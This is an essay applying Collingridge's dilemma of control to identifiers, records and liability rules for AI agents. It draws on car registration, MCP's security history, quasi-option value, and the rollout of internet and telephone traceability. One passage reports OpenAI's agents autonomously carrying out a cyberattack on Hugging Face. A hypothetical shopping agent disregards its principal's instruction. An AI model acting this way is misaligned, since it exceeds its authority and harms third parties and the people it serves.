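# The Collingridge dilemma and accountability infrastructure for AI agents

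## The dilemma of control and what makes an AI agent accountable

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem of timing in the control of technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its effects to decide what to change. By the time they do know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) as the "dilemma of control". People who write rules or standards for AI agents, the AI systems that now book travel, fill in forms and buy goods for people, face the same dilemma. They have to decide how to identify these agents, what the agents must record and who pays when an agent does harm, before most of the evidence about that harm is available.

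*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) traces the argument to two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects. People must know that the effects exist or will occur, and they must be able to change the technology to avoid them. The two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, people can change the technology but don't know enough about its effects, which Collingridge called the prediction horn of the dilemma. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow", which is the control horn. Control becomes slow mainly because of entrenchment, in which other technologies grow up around the new one, so changing it means changing them too.

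### The motor car of 1908

Collingridge's example, as Croy retells it, was the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but they could not have foreseen air pollution, lead in petrol or the drain on non-renewable resources. Today those effects are well known but very hard to undo.

People in 1908 did complain about cars, but mostly about different things. Hansard (1908), the official report of debates in the British Parliament, records Lord Willoughby telling the House of Lords on 29 July that dust from cars was tormenting people who lived beside country roads. He cited newspaper reports of 932 motor accidents and 215 deaths in 1907, and worried about the supply of horses for the army. Lord Montagu of Beaulieu, a keen motorist, put the number of cars at about 60,000 and warned that drastic legislation would damage a growing trade. The government preferred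 to wait, in the hope that a later law "may be permanent and not have to be tinkered with continually". Collingridge would have advised nearly the opposite, which is to prefer decisions that are easy to correct when acting in ignorance. The dust turned out to be easier to solve than the other problems, and Montagu was already reporting good results from dustless road surfaces in Hampshire.

The dilemma is less strict than it first sounds. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, find that it rests on assumptions about time, knowledge and who has the power to act, and they point out that Collingridge never says precisely when "early" ends and "late" begins. Croy objects that knowledge comes by degrees. The electric car of 1990 was new in a sense, yet its consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. *If Innovation in AI Systematically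 Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper that applies the dilemma to AI, notes that Collingridge did not think it insurmountable. The dilemma therefore does not prove that early rules are always made without foresight, because how much rule-makers can foresee depends on what the rule is for.

British car law has an example of this from five years earlier. In March 1903, according to Hansard (1903), the MP Howard Vincent asked for cars to carry a conspicuous number so that people they injured could identify the owners. Other European countries already had such numbers, and Vincent complained that he had been given the same non-committal answer for three years. The *Motor Car Act 1903* then required every owner to register a car with the local council, which assigned it a number to display. Britain had only around 8,500 cars in 1904, when the system began, compared with 28.5 million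 in 2002, according to AM Online (2003). Parliament could do this without forecasting smog, because it already knew that some drivers would hurt people and drive off. Making someone answerable for a technology can take much less foresight than deciding what the technology should become.

### Agents, principals and accountability

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as calling software tools or making payments, with limited supervision. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots and traditional software. A chatbot interacts only with its user, while an agent also interacts with the outside world, such as an airline's website. An agent can also work from a vague request, filling in details that traditional software would need spelled out. This ability makes agents useful, but it is also how they come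 to do things that nobody asked for.

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. An agent can pass part of its task to another agent, which can pass it on again. A delegation chain is the sequence through which authority passes from the principal to the agent that finally acts.

AI agents are not legal persons under present law, so a victim cannot sue one. Accountability infrastructure is the set of shared identifiers, records and legal rules by which people can trace an agent's action to someone who must answer for it. This sense of accountability is narrower than the usual one in writing on Collingridge, because it concerns single acts, such as a payment or the deletion of a file. When Genus and Stirling (2018) argue in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that the many writers who cite Collingridge neglect accountability, they chiefly mean whether innovators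 and institutions answer to the public for the direction that innovation takes.

### A purchase that goes wrong

Suppose the owner of a small office asks her AI agent to buy a printer for no more than £300, and tells it she does not want a refurbished one. Her agent, which runs on a large AI company's service, hands the job to a shopping agent that belongs to a price-comparison firm. The shopping agent orders a refurbished printer for £240 from a seller that does not accept returns. The printer breaks within a week.

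The seller delivered what the order described, so the owner has to seek her money from someone else. Perhaps her own agent dropped the condition about refurbished goods when it passed the job on, in which case the AI company looks responsible. Perhaps the shopping agent received the condition and chose the lower price anyway, which would point to the comparison firm. Or she may be wrong that she typed the condition at all. These explanations look identical from outside because each involves the same order, payment and bad printer.

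She first needs to know whose agent placed the order. At present, websites often have little information to identify it. Many bots give a name, but HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) found that a significant portion of requests labelled as coming from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots did not come from those companies' infrastructure. Agents that work through a regular browser may give no bot name at all, and Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) points out that controls based on bot names miss them. Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, which means authenticating a legal identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a number plate. As with a plate, the name behind the identifier can stay hidden until someone with the authority to request it does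 so.

Suppose the binding works perfectly but there is no record. Everyone knows that the comparison firm's agent bought the printer on behalf of the owner's agent, and so on behalf of the owner, but nobody can show what she asked for. Chan and colleagues suggest that identity binding could supply evidence that an agent entered a contract for a particular principal. In this dispute, that evidence would work against the owner, because it ties her to the purchase without showing the limits she set. When there is only an identifier, the loss tends to fall on whoever is easiest to identify, which will often be the customer.

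In the opposite case, she has an excellent record but no party who must answer for the loss. The logs show that the shopping agent received the condition and bought a refurbished printer anyway. But she can't find who owns the account behind the agent, or she finds the firm and no rule settles whether it answers for its agent to a stranger with whom it has no contract. Either way, she can show how she lost £240 but has found nobody who clearly has to repay her. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), writing after a workshop on agent infrastructure with academics, AI labs, regulators and industry, make the same point about larger harms, arguing that people injured by an untraceable agent have no recourse. Their example is a cyberattack that OpenAI's agents carried out autonomously on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators eventually traced the attack to OpenAI, but a malicious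 operator who hid its involvement might be much harder to find.

The remaining combination is liability without proof. Suppose the law clearly requires whoever operates an agent to pay when the agent ignores its instructions. The comparison firm replies that its agent never received the condition, and produces its own log, which it could have edited. The owner's chat history shows what she typed but not what her agent passed on. Hiring an expert to find out would cost more than several printers, so she will probably never use her legal right to payment.

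A legislature could address the lack of proof by making one party pay regardless of fault, such as the operator of the agent that placed the order. This rule would require far less evidence about who dropped the instruction, but it would still require a reliable identifier. It would also weaken the upstream AI company's incentive to pass instructions on correctly. The choice of a liability rule therefore partly determines what agents need to record, and a body that sets either the rule or the recording requirements without considering the other may inadvertently determine both.

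The same problem arose on a smaller scale under the 1903 Act, because a number plate identifies a car but not its driver. If a driver who had committed an offence refused to give a name, the Act required the car's owner to hand over any information that might identify the driver, and made it an offence not to. There were also usually bystanders who had seen what happened on the road. No bystanders see one agent pass an instruction to another, so the exchange leaves no trace unless one of the systems involved records it.

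### Choosing the rules while use is growing

Measurements of agent traffic suggest a situation close to that of Britain in 1904, with small numbers rising fast. HUMAN Security, which protects websites against bots, reports that traffic from agents and agentic browsers (browsers with an agent built in) grew 7,851% in 2025, a roughly eightyfold increase from a very low base. In December 2025 agents still made up only 1.7% of the AI-driven traffic it observed, most of which came from crawlers collecting training data. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) gives a more recent count from Packer's detection service, which found that agents made up 0.2% of 9.8 million website visitors over thirty days ending in late November 2026.

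Other estimates are much larger. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, 2026), written for the network company Cloudflare, reports that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and presents this as agent traffic crossing a threshold. But the figure includes crawlers and ordinary bots, so it is a poor guide to how many agents are acting for people. Packer's sample comes from a few dozen customers, and it counts only visitors with a full browser, so it misses agents that connect directly to a company's systems. There may be many of these. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that at the payments company Stripe, agents issue 70% of the commands that fetch data through its programming interface.

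The growth in agent traffic is harder to dispute than its level. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports HUMAN Security's finding that agent traffic in October 2026 was 2.6 times its September level and about eight times its August level, largely because Meta had launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop. Only 1.9% of October's agent requests reached a checkout page. No one knows whether the growth will continue, and Packer compares extrapolating it to predicting a toddler's height from the first two months of growth. But if rule-makers wait for the growth to settle, companies will by then have built on whatever identifiers and records they happen to be using.

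Companies have good reason to settle payments and liability for AI agents quickly. Osmonbekov quotes Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, as saying that agents cannot take a full part in the online economy because nobody has solved these two problems. Visa, Stripe, Coinbase and DoorDash are among the companies that have launched interfaces for agents, and each has to decide, at least for its own customers, how an agent shows that it is authorized to act. Hadfield and colleagues describe the many shared protocols under development as early-stage. Argentina's Congress has also been considering a bill to give legal personhood to companies that agents operate, and a similar proposal appeared in Delaware in July 2026. Creating a new kind of legal person is a major step while agents are only one online visitor in five hundred, and abolishing it would be awkward once people had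 signed contracts with such companies.

### The infrastructure is a technology too

Chan and colleagues make a useful distinction between agents and the infrastructure around them, using an analogy from road safety. Training a driver changes the driver, while traffic lights and roundabouts change the conditions under which everyone drives. Retraining a model to follow instructions more closely is like driver training, whereas a shared identifier or a liability rule is like a traffic light.

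The dilemma applies on both sides of that line, and probably harder on the infrastructure side. An AI company can replace its own model without asking anyone, but agent IDs, as Chan and colleagues observe, are useful only if other parties can recognise them. An ID scheme is easy to redesign while few websites read it, but it does little good at that stage. By the time it is widely useful, thousands of organisations have written software that depends on its current form. Other tools, such as a mechanism for undoing an agent's mistakes, avoid this problem because they help even the first company that installs them.

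The designers of an identity system also do not know what effects it will have. The number plate was meant to help an injured pedestrian find a car's owner. Cameras now read plates automatically and log the journeys of drivers who have injured nobody, a use that Howard Vincent is unlikely to have foreseen. Hadfield and colleagues favour IDs for agents but already see some ways they could cause harm. A central registry could expose sensitive information about principals, and ordinary people might have to prove that they are not agents. It is also unclear what an ID would refer to, because an agent, unlike a car, can be copied, split into versions or merged with another. A scheme may have to cover both agents that last 20 milliseconds and agents that last 20 years.

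If accountability infrastructure for AI agents is left until there is evidence of harm, much of that evidence may never be collected. Smog from cars became visible without anyone keeping records, but many of the harms that agents do will be small losses with several possible explanations. Without identifiers and records, nobody will be able to count these losses or tell which kinds of failure are common. Building the infrastructure early carries the opposite risk, that a record format designed around today's agents captures the wrong information and stays in use because it has become the standard.

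## Testing whether a design decision can be undone

Collingridge did not think that better prediction would solve the dilemma. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in treating error as an unavoidable part of human decisions, and he thought that people choosing a new technology usually act under ignorance, unable even to list the outcomes that might follow. He therefore advised them to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. In the definition that Croy quotes, a decision is highly corrigible when people would soon find any mistake in it without spending much, and when the costs of the mistake are low and "can be eliminated quickly and at little expense". (AI safety researchers use the same word for a system that accepts correction from its operators, which is a different idea.)

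This definition can be used to test any proposed identifier, record format or liability rule by asking how soon an error would show, how much harm it would do while it lasted, how long correcting it would take, and how much the correction would cost.

### The four questions

Suppose a government issues identifiers to agents, and impostors learn to copy them. Customers will complain the same day if a copied identifier makes payments fail, but if the payments go through under another firm's name, the error may stay hidden until that firm disputes a bill. Errors in record formats can take longer to show, because nobody notices that a log lacks a field until someone needs it to settle a dispute. The office owner who received the wrong printer would have found a gap in her agent's log only after the printer broke. Faults in a liability rule come out in court cases, and few people sue over £240,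 so those faults can take years to appear.

How much harm an error does before it is fixed depends partly on whether people can reverse what the agents did. Chan and colleagues propose rollbacks, which are tools for voiding or undoing an agent's actions, much as banks void fraudulent payments. With rollbacks, a flawed identifier does less damage during the months it takes to replace. But no tool can undo an injury caused by a robot, and online merchants may resist rollbacks because unpredictable cancellations make it hard to plan for demand. Rollbacks also create a moral hazard, because users who can reverse any purchase have less reason to watch their agents. Chan and colleagues suggest addressing this with insurance premiums or deductibles.

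How long it takes to correct a design decision depends on the slowest party that has to take part. A new identifier works only once websites, payment firms and agent developers have all changed their software. An amendment to a statute has to wait for parliamentary time, and then usually for a transition period.

According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge used "control cost" to mean the cost of applying a remedy. But in a passage that Croy quotes, he used "control costs" to mean what people pay in advance to keep a decision easy to correct. Anyone comparing two designs needs to consider both costs separately, because the cost of flexibility is certain and comes early, while the cost of a remedy arises only if the decision turns out to be wrong. Where nobody can estimate the cost of a remedy, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes little capital.

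Limiting the damage from an error is sometimes easier than correcting it faster. Collingridge called a technology insensitive to error when people can find and remedy a mistake quickly and the mistake makes little difference to the final pay-off. A payment network could become less sensitive to error by limiting each unsupervised purchase by an agent to, say, £50. A flaw in the agents' identifiers would then cost less each month it went unrepaired.

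### Entrenchment in an agent protocol

Correction times and control costs rise as other people build on a design. A current example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format through which agents use external tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) puts the number of tools MCP now supports at over 170,000.

In March 2025, MCP added an optional method for controlling access to servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. It relied on Dynamic Client Registration, in which an agent's software registers itself with a server as it connects. Many server developers lacked the expertise to implement this safely. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues that tested real servers with access control and found flaws in this step in 96.6% of them, such as one that let attackers intercept authorisation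 codes. The protocol moved to a different method eight months later, in November 2025, but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would still work. The specification was therefore corrected fairly quickly, but the flaws will remain for as long as people use the fallback.

In April 2026, the firm OX Security disclosed another problem. MCP's official software kits pass the commands that launch local servers to the operating system without checking them, so an attacker who can alter a configuration file may be able to run any code. One proposed fix was to launch only verified servers. This would have broken the way every existing local server starts until each server's author published a conforming description and every client developer enforced it. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in MCP, because the protocol is designed for trustworthy configurations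 and leaves safeguards to application developers. Whether or not Anthropic is right, each new server adds to the work of making the fix.

A single firm can rarely end this kind of lock-in. As Chan and colleagues explain, a firm that leaves a common protocol may lose important traffic and see no benefit until enough others have left too. Secure versions of older internet protocols spread slowly for similar reasons.

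AI may reduce part of the cost of undoing a design decision. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) distinguishes the labour of switching systems, such as mapping data formats and testing connections, from the difficulty of getting others to switch. AI agents can do the labour, so lock-in that consists only of labour should disappear. The remaining lock-in comes from information that users cannot export and counterparties who refuse to move. Estimates of control cost based on past software migrations therefore probably overstate the labour, but they may still be about right for the difficulty of getting others to switch.

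### Warning signs

Once a count of servers shows that a technology is entrenched, it is too late to prevent the entrenchment. Collingridge looked for earlier signs in large projects such as system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Genus and Stirling list long lead time, large unit size, capital intensity and dependence on specialised infrastructure as signs. These features can make a technology cheaper to run at scale, but slower and more expensive to change if it was the wrong choice. Each has a rough counterpart in software and in law.

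| Warning sign | In software | In law |
|---|---|---|
| Long lead time | Years pass between agreement on a specification and its first real use, so faults appear after most of the money has gone | A statute has a long transition period, or only an appeal court can settle what it means |
| Large unit size | One registry or one master key serves every agent, so nobody can try a replacement on a few users first | One rule covers shopping assistants and surgical robots alike, so an amendment for one affects the other |
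| Capital intensity | Identity keys sit inside chips, or every website has bought its own verification system | Firms have bought insurance and signed long contracts that assume the rule will stay |
| Dependence on specialised infrastructure | Agents cannot work when one company's verification service is down | The rule has no effect without a particular certifier or regulator |

Capital intensity matters most for agents with bodies. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (2026) points out that owners cannot replace such agents every two years, as they can smartphones. It also warns that proprietary protocols could lock in constraints if they become dominant before anyone knows what agents need. Google's transport protocol QUIC was highly successful within the company, but it needed years of standardisation and significant redesign to become a general part of the internet.

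Collingridge concluded from these cases that decision-makers should keep options open, for instance by relying on many small units instead of a few large ones. Croy objects that nobody can maximise the number of options, because every decision closes some and opens others, and the total is always practically infinite. Croy would instead consider how many useful options remain, and calls this versatility. This correction is fair and easy to apply to identifiers. A scheme with one format and three independent issuers is more versatile than a scheme with forty optional data fields and a single issuer, because users can switch if an issuer fails.

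Planners can also reject flexible designs because of what Collingridge called the hedging circle. In his energy example, planners assumed generous growth in demand, just in case, and expanded the existing system of large power stations to meet it. Consumers then adjusted to the extra supply, demand rose, and the forecast appeared correct. Because planners thought of error as failing to supply enough power, expanding the old system always looked safer than investing in decentralised supply or efficiency.

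A registry of agents could start the same circle. Planners who fear leaving any agent untraceable might build it to hold every agent anyone might run. Websites would then demand registration because it is available, and developers would register even an agent that only checks the weather. The number of entries would make the large registry look necessary. To avoid this, planners would have to weigh the downsides of building too much as well as too little.

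### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists define the value of flexibility more exactly as quasi-option value, the expected gain from keeping a choice open so that later information can be used. Arrow and Fisher introduced the concept in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry developed the same idea in a separate paper that year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives three conditions for it: the outcome must be uncertain, the action must be irreversible, and delay must offer a chance to learn more.

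*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) sets out the idea in a two-period model in which a planner decides whether to develop a piece of land. Development cannot be reversed. Developing now brings a known benefit *B* in the first period and, in the second, either a gain *g* with probability *p* or a loss *l* with probability 1 − *p*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that *B* = 10, *g* = 60, *l* = 40 and *p* = 0.5. The expected return in the second period is 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10, so developing now is worth 10 + 10 = 20. A planner who expects to learn nothing would value waiting at only 10, the expected return from developing later, and so would develop at once. If the planner will instead know by the second period which outcome is coming, waiting is worth 0.5 × 60 = 30, because the planner develops only after good news. The quasi-option value is the difference between the two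 values of waiting, 30 − 10 = 20, which equals the expected loss that waiting avoids, (1 − *p*) × *l*.

Irreversible actions can still be right. If *B* were 25 instead of 10, developing now would be worth 35 and waiting would still be worth 30. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher as saying that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which the decision-maker then weighs against the costs as usual. The argument also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that quasi-option value is formally the same as the value investment theorists place on an option to postpone a purchase, and that both apply to people who care only about expected returns.

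*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, cites a warning that staged decisions count as options only when there is a credible right to act later, a limit on the downside and a real decision still to make. A temporary registry with no budget for a replacement leaves no real decision to make, because everyone knows it will be renewed.

### When delay is also irreversible

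Delay can also do permanent harm, although the argument so far seems to favour waiting. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of irreversibility that "work in opposite directions". Money spent on cutting pollution is hard to recover, which is a reason to wait, but pollution that stays in the environment is hard to remove, which is a reason to act.

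Pindyck's numerical example shows how close the choice between acting now and waiting can be. A policy to end the emission of a pollutant costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours adopting it now, by $0.5 billion. But the policy could also be delayed for ten years and adopted only if the damage turns out to be serious. Compared with waiting, acting now has an opportunity cost of $1.330 billion, because the spending might prove unnecessary, and a benefit of $1.243 billion from avoided pollution. Waiting is therefore better by $87 million. If the pollutant disappears from the environment at 1% a year instead of 2%, the benefit of acting now rises to $1.492 billion, and acting now is better by $162 million.

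Accountability infrastructure has both kinds of irreversibility. Governments and firms cannot recover what they spend on building a registry and connecting to it. Waiting is also irreversible, because evidence that no system records is permanently lost, much as a pollutant that never decays does permanent damage. A regulator who postpones a decision on identifiers may not even keep the choice open, because firms go on building in the meantime.

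Some information also comes only from acting. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning, and their example is drilling exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development. They contrast it with independent learning, such as research into the medicinal uses of plants, which doesn't require clearing a forest. They think independent learning is often more relevant to environmental decisions. Agent identifiers look more like the oil wells. Researchers can study forgery in a laboratory, but they have to issue some identifiers to find out whether websites will honour them.

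That is a reason to start small, and how small depends on how quickly people learn from use. If the first few hundred users reveal most of the problems, a pilot of that size is enough. If knowledge grows steadily with use, gradual expansion may be better. Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues (2024), in *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature*, prove that when investing more speeds up learning, gradual investment is optimal under some conditions. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, consider a regulator overseeing a company that has different interests and may have better information. In their model, people learn both from scaling up a technology and from the passage of time. The policy with the best worst-case result is a cap on how far the company can scale up in each period, adjusted as evidence arrives.

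### An invented example: a registry or replaceable credentials

This example uses invented figures to show how the four questions fit together. A government wants agents to carry identifiers for the next ten years and has two designs. One is a permanent central registry, which costs 10 units a year to run. The other uses short-lived credentials, which are digital certificates that several organisations can issue and that expire after a few weeks. It costs 13 units a year because the certificates must be renewed and the issuers checked.

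Suppose a serious flaw appears in whichever design the government chose and causes losses of 15 units a year until it is fixed. Fixing the registry takes 4 years and 60 units because every website reads its entries directly. Fixing the credentials takes 1 year and 10 units because issuers can change the format as old certificates expire.

| | Central registry | Replaceable credentials |
|---|---|---|
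| Running cost over ten years | 100 | 130 |
| Losses during correction | 60 | 15 |
| Control cost | 60 | 10 |
| Total if there is no flaw | 100 | 130 |
| Total if there is a flaw | 220 | 155 |

The replaceable design costs 30 more to run and saves 95 in losses and repairs if there is a flaw, so it is cheaper on average when the chance of a flaw is greater than 30 ÷ 95, or about 32%. If the government estimates the chance at 50%, the expected cost is 160 for the registry and 142.5 for the credentials. At 10%, the registry is cheaper, at 112 against 132.5.

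The calculation leaves out detection time because an equally long delay in noticing the flaw costs the same under both designs. But expiring certificates might reveal faults sooner, since issuers handle each one every few weeks. If that revealed the flaw a year earlier, the saving would rise from 95 to 110 and the threshold would fall to about 27%. Cheaper software labour would raise the threshold, to about 49% if AI agents cut both repair bills by two thirds and correction times stayed the same.

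### Can anyone price corrigibility?

Croy's main objection to Collingridge is that developers can't calculate how much corrigibility to buy when they have to decide. Corrigibility costs money, and how much is worth buying depends on the cost of monitoring, the cost of errors and the time needed to correct them. Estimating these requires predicting the effects of a new technology, which Collingridge says people can't do. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Croy concludes that the advice to choose the corrigible path is useless in particular cases.

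Collingridge answered that a person can judge flexibility "from the system itself", without knowing how it will interact with the world. This is true of most of the figures in the registry example. Engineers can estimate running costs from the design, and correction time and control cost by counting the organisations that would have to change their software. But the yearly loss and the chance of a flaw depend on what criminals, customers and agents do. Croy is right that inspecting the system will not reveal those figures, and that without them there is no reason to think the extra 30 units are well spent.

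However, the government doesn't need to know either figure precisely, only whether each one is above or below a threshold. If the yearly loss were 5 units instead of 15, the threshold for the chance of a flaw would be 46%, and if the loss were 30, it would be 21%. Even if the flaw caused no losses at all, the replaceable design would be worth buying when the chance of a flaw was above 60%, because it is so much cheaper to repair. Someone who thinks a flaw is as likely as not has only to decide whether the yearly loss would be more than about 3.3 units, which is much easier than estimating the loss itself.

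Experience with similar systems can help estimate the chance of a flaw. Genus and Stirling note that, for Collingridge, similar decisions may provide the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes, even when nobody yet knows how the new technology will work in practice. MCP had to replace its first registration method within eight months. This is only one case, but it suggests that a 32% chance of a serious flaw over ten years is a low estimate for a new identity scheme.

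Flexibility can also be too expensive. If the credentials cost 20 units a year instead of 13, the extra cost over ten years would be 100, which is more than the 95 they could save even if a flaw were certain. A less flexible design can also be the better choice when a project is urgent, as in Croy's examples of the race to the moon and the search for a cure for AIDS. The two designs may also differ in reliability. Short-lived credentials have more parts that can fail, and if they were certain to develop a flaw, they would be the cheaper choice only if the registry had more than a 46% chance of one.

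This reply to Croy works for errors that people can describe, but not for the smog of 1908, which nobody would have known to include in the yearly loss. It also fails where correction doesn't end the harm. If the registry leaks the names behind every agent, no repair will make them secret again, so four years of losses is the wrong measure of the damage. Croy's own proposal, which is more modest than Collingridge's, holds up better in these cases. Croy proposes that when people know very little, they should pursue several different designs and make sure that some are easy to correct, with monitoring from the start.

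### What Collingridge's readers leave out

The same calculation can give different results depending on who supplies the figures. A company that runs a registry may honestly estimate a small yearly loss because the losses fall on people outside the company. Collingridge also wrote about this political side of the problem. Genus and Stirling reviewed the literature on responsible innovation, a movement that wants researchers and companies to consider social effects early. They found that it often cites the dilemma and sometimes mentions corrigibility, but seldom goes further. It tends to leave out the hedging circle, the problems of scale, and Collingridge's explanation of why people leave errors uncorrected.

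Competition is part of that explanation, because once rivals are all trying to improve the same design, few look for a different one. Dogmatism is another part, since people with an interest in an entrenched technology protect it from criticism and often pay for the expert advice about it. Genus and Stirling mention Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Collingridge expected experts to disagree and saw nothing wrong with their acting as advocates. He thought the danger came from secrecy and unequal funding, which leave one side without effective critics.

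He also wanted the people affected by a technology to have real power over it. Following the political scientist Charles Lindblom, he favoured small steps that interest groups negotiate, with each group holding a veto. By contrast, MCP's two lead maintainers hold lifetime appointments and have ultimate authority over its direction, according to Bucknall and colleagues. MCP belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, where each of eight top-tier members, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, appoints one person to the governing board. The next tier shares one seat, and the lower tiers have none.

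A small group can change a specification quickly, as MCP's maintainers did with registration, whereas a process with many vetoes could have taken years. But the small group also decides what counts as an error. When OX Security reported the problem with launch commands, the company that had created the protocol classified it as someone else's responsibility. That may have been reasonable, but developers who disagreed had no vote on it.

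Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for not saying how to decide who counts as affected, or how to stop powerful groups from dominating the discussion. They also see a tension between the small steps he recommends and problems that need large and urgent change, such as climate change. A body that uses the test for AI agents will have to work out the missing details itself, for example by deciding whether a shopping agent's customer can report a flaw in the agent's identifier and require the issuer to respond.

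## What it took to add traceability to older networks

The central registry in the invented example took four years to repair. Four real networks give a better idea of how long such repairs take, because people added identity or traceability to each one after millions of users already depended on it. One repair took about seven years, and another began in 2000 and is still incomplete.

### False return addresses on the internet

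Each packet of data on the internet carries a source address, which works like the return address on an envelope. Routers need only the destination address to deliver the packet, so a sender can usually put someone else's address as the source. Attackers do this to hide and to multiply their traffic. They send small requests to thousands of servers under the victim's address, and the servers send much larger replies to the victim. In 2018 an attack of this kind on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, reached 1.35 terabits a second.

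In 1989, Steven Bellovin, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described attacks that used forged addresses. In May 2000, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued the standard remedy, a recommendation known as BCP 38. Under BCP 38, each network operator should drop any outgoing packet whose source address doesn't belong to that operator's customers. Operators already know which addresses they have given out, so the check is simple in principle.

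But the IETF can't make operators follow its recommendations, and they have little reason of their own to follow this one. An operator that installs the filter stops its customers from attacking others with forged packets, but it still receives forged packets from every network that hasn't installed one.

Beverly, Berger and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Deployed Internet Source Address Validation Filtering*, collected tests from about 12,000 computers. Of those able to test their provider's filters, 31% could forge any address, and four years of measurements showed no improvement. The tests became the continuing *Spoofer* project at CAIDA, an internet research centre. Volunteers install software that periodically tries to send packets with forged addresses. According to a post for the Internet Society (2013), about 25% of networks allowed forgery, and in the project's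 data for the year to August 2019 the share was still at least a quarter. These figures are rough because volunteers choose which networks they test, but they give no sign that the problem is going away.

Even if about three quarters of networks filter, that may not be enough to stop an attacker. The Internet Society post pointed out that an attacker doesn't need many open networks.

Researchers have tried to persuade operators to fix their networks. In *Spoofer Project*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, Luckie (2017) described nearly a year of emailing networks that had failed the project's test, and asked readers to contact anyone they knew there. By 2019 the project had persuaded operators to fix 352 blocks of addresses, but knew of roughly ten times as many that were still open.

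### Caller identity on telephone networks

Telephone networks had a similar weakness. A caller using internet telephony can often display a false number, known as spoofing, to pose as a bank or a neighbour. Congress knew about this by 2010 at the latest, when the Truth in Caller ID Act made it illegal to spoof a number to defraud someone, but a ban is hard to enforce when nobody can tell where a call came from.

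The technical remedy is a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal from the US telephone regulator, explains how it works. The company that puts a call onto the network signs it with a digital certificate, and the company that delivers the call checks the signature. The signer also grades the call, giving it an A if it knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number, or a B if it knows the customer but hasn't verified the number. A C usually means only that the call passed through the signer's network, for example from abroad. The signature identifies a phone company that vouches for the call, and anyone who wants the caller's name has to get it from that company.

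Unlike the IETF, the US government could compel adoption. In the TRACED Act of 2019, Congress told the FCC to require STIR/SHAKEN, and the FCC's order in the Federal Register (2020) gave phone companies until 30 June 2021. Many small companies had until 2022 or 2023, because the cost was high compared with their revenue. Older equipment that doesn't use internet protocols can't carry the signatures, and Congress exempted it.

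Five years after the main deadline, only about half of calls arrive with a signature. TransNexus, which sells software against robocalls (automated calls that play a recording), measures this from the calls its customers receive. The share fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, according to figures the FCC cites. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports a recovery to 54.8%, the highest share TransNexus has recorded. Signatures are much more common among the largest companies. TNS (2025), which analyses calls for carriers, found that 84% of the traffic between seven of them carried verified signatures in the first half of 2025.

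TransNexus blamed the earlier fall partly on companies that send calls over older lines, where the signature is lost. Trade groups told the FCC that scammers deliberately choose these routes. The FCC could have banned sending calls this way in 2020, but it did not want to interfere with routing while companies were just starting to adopt the system, and it did not propose a ban until May 2026.

Many signatures are also misleading. Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 spoofed calls that played a fake recording of President Biden's voice, because its customer had certified its right to use the numbers. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found an A or a B on more than half of them. Honest companies can also give spoofed calls an A. In about 45 of the cases in TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations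 in 2025*, spoofed calls with an A came from a calling platform that hackers had taken over.

Some of this is self-interest, since phone companies earn money from the calls they carry. But the company that signs a call may also know only the first of several resellers between it and the caller. This is the telephone equivalent of a delegation chain, and the FCC calls the result a "knowledge gap". It proposes requiring the company that deals directly with the caller to choose the grade.

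The grades are still informative on average. In August 2026, TransNexus classified 1.6% of calls with an A as robocalls, compared with 3.8% of those with a B and 7.8% of those with a C.

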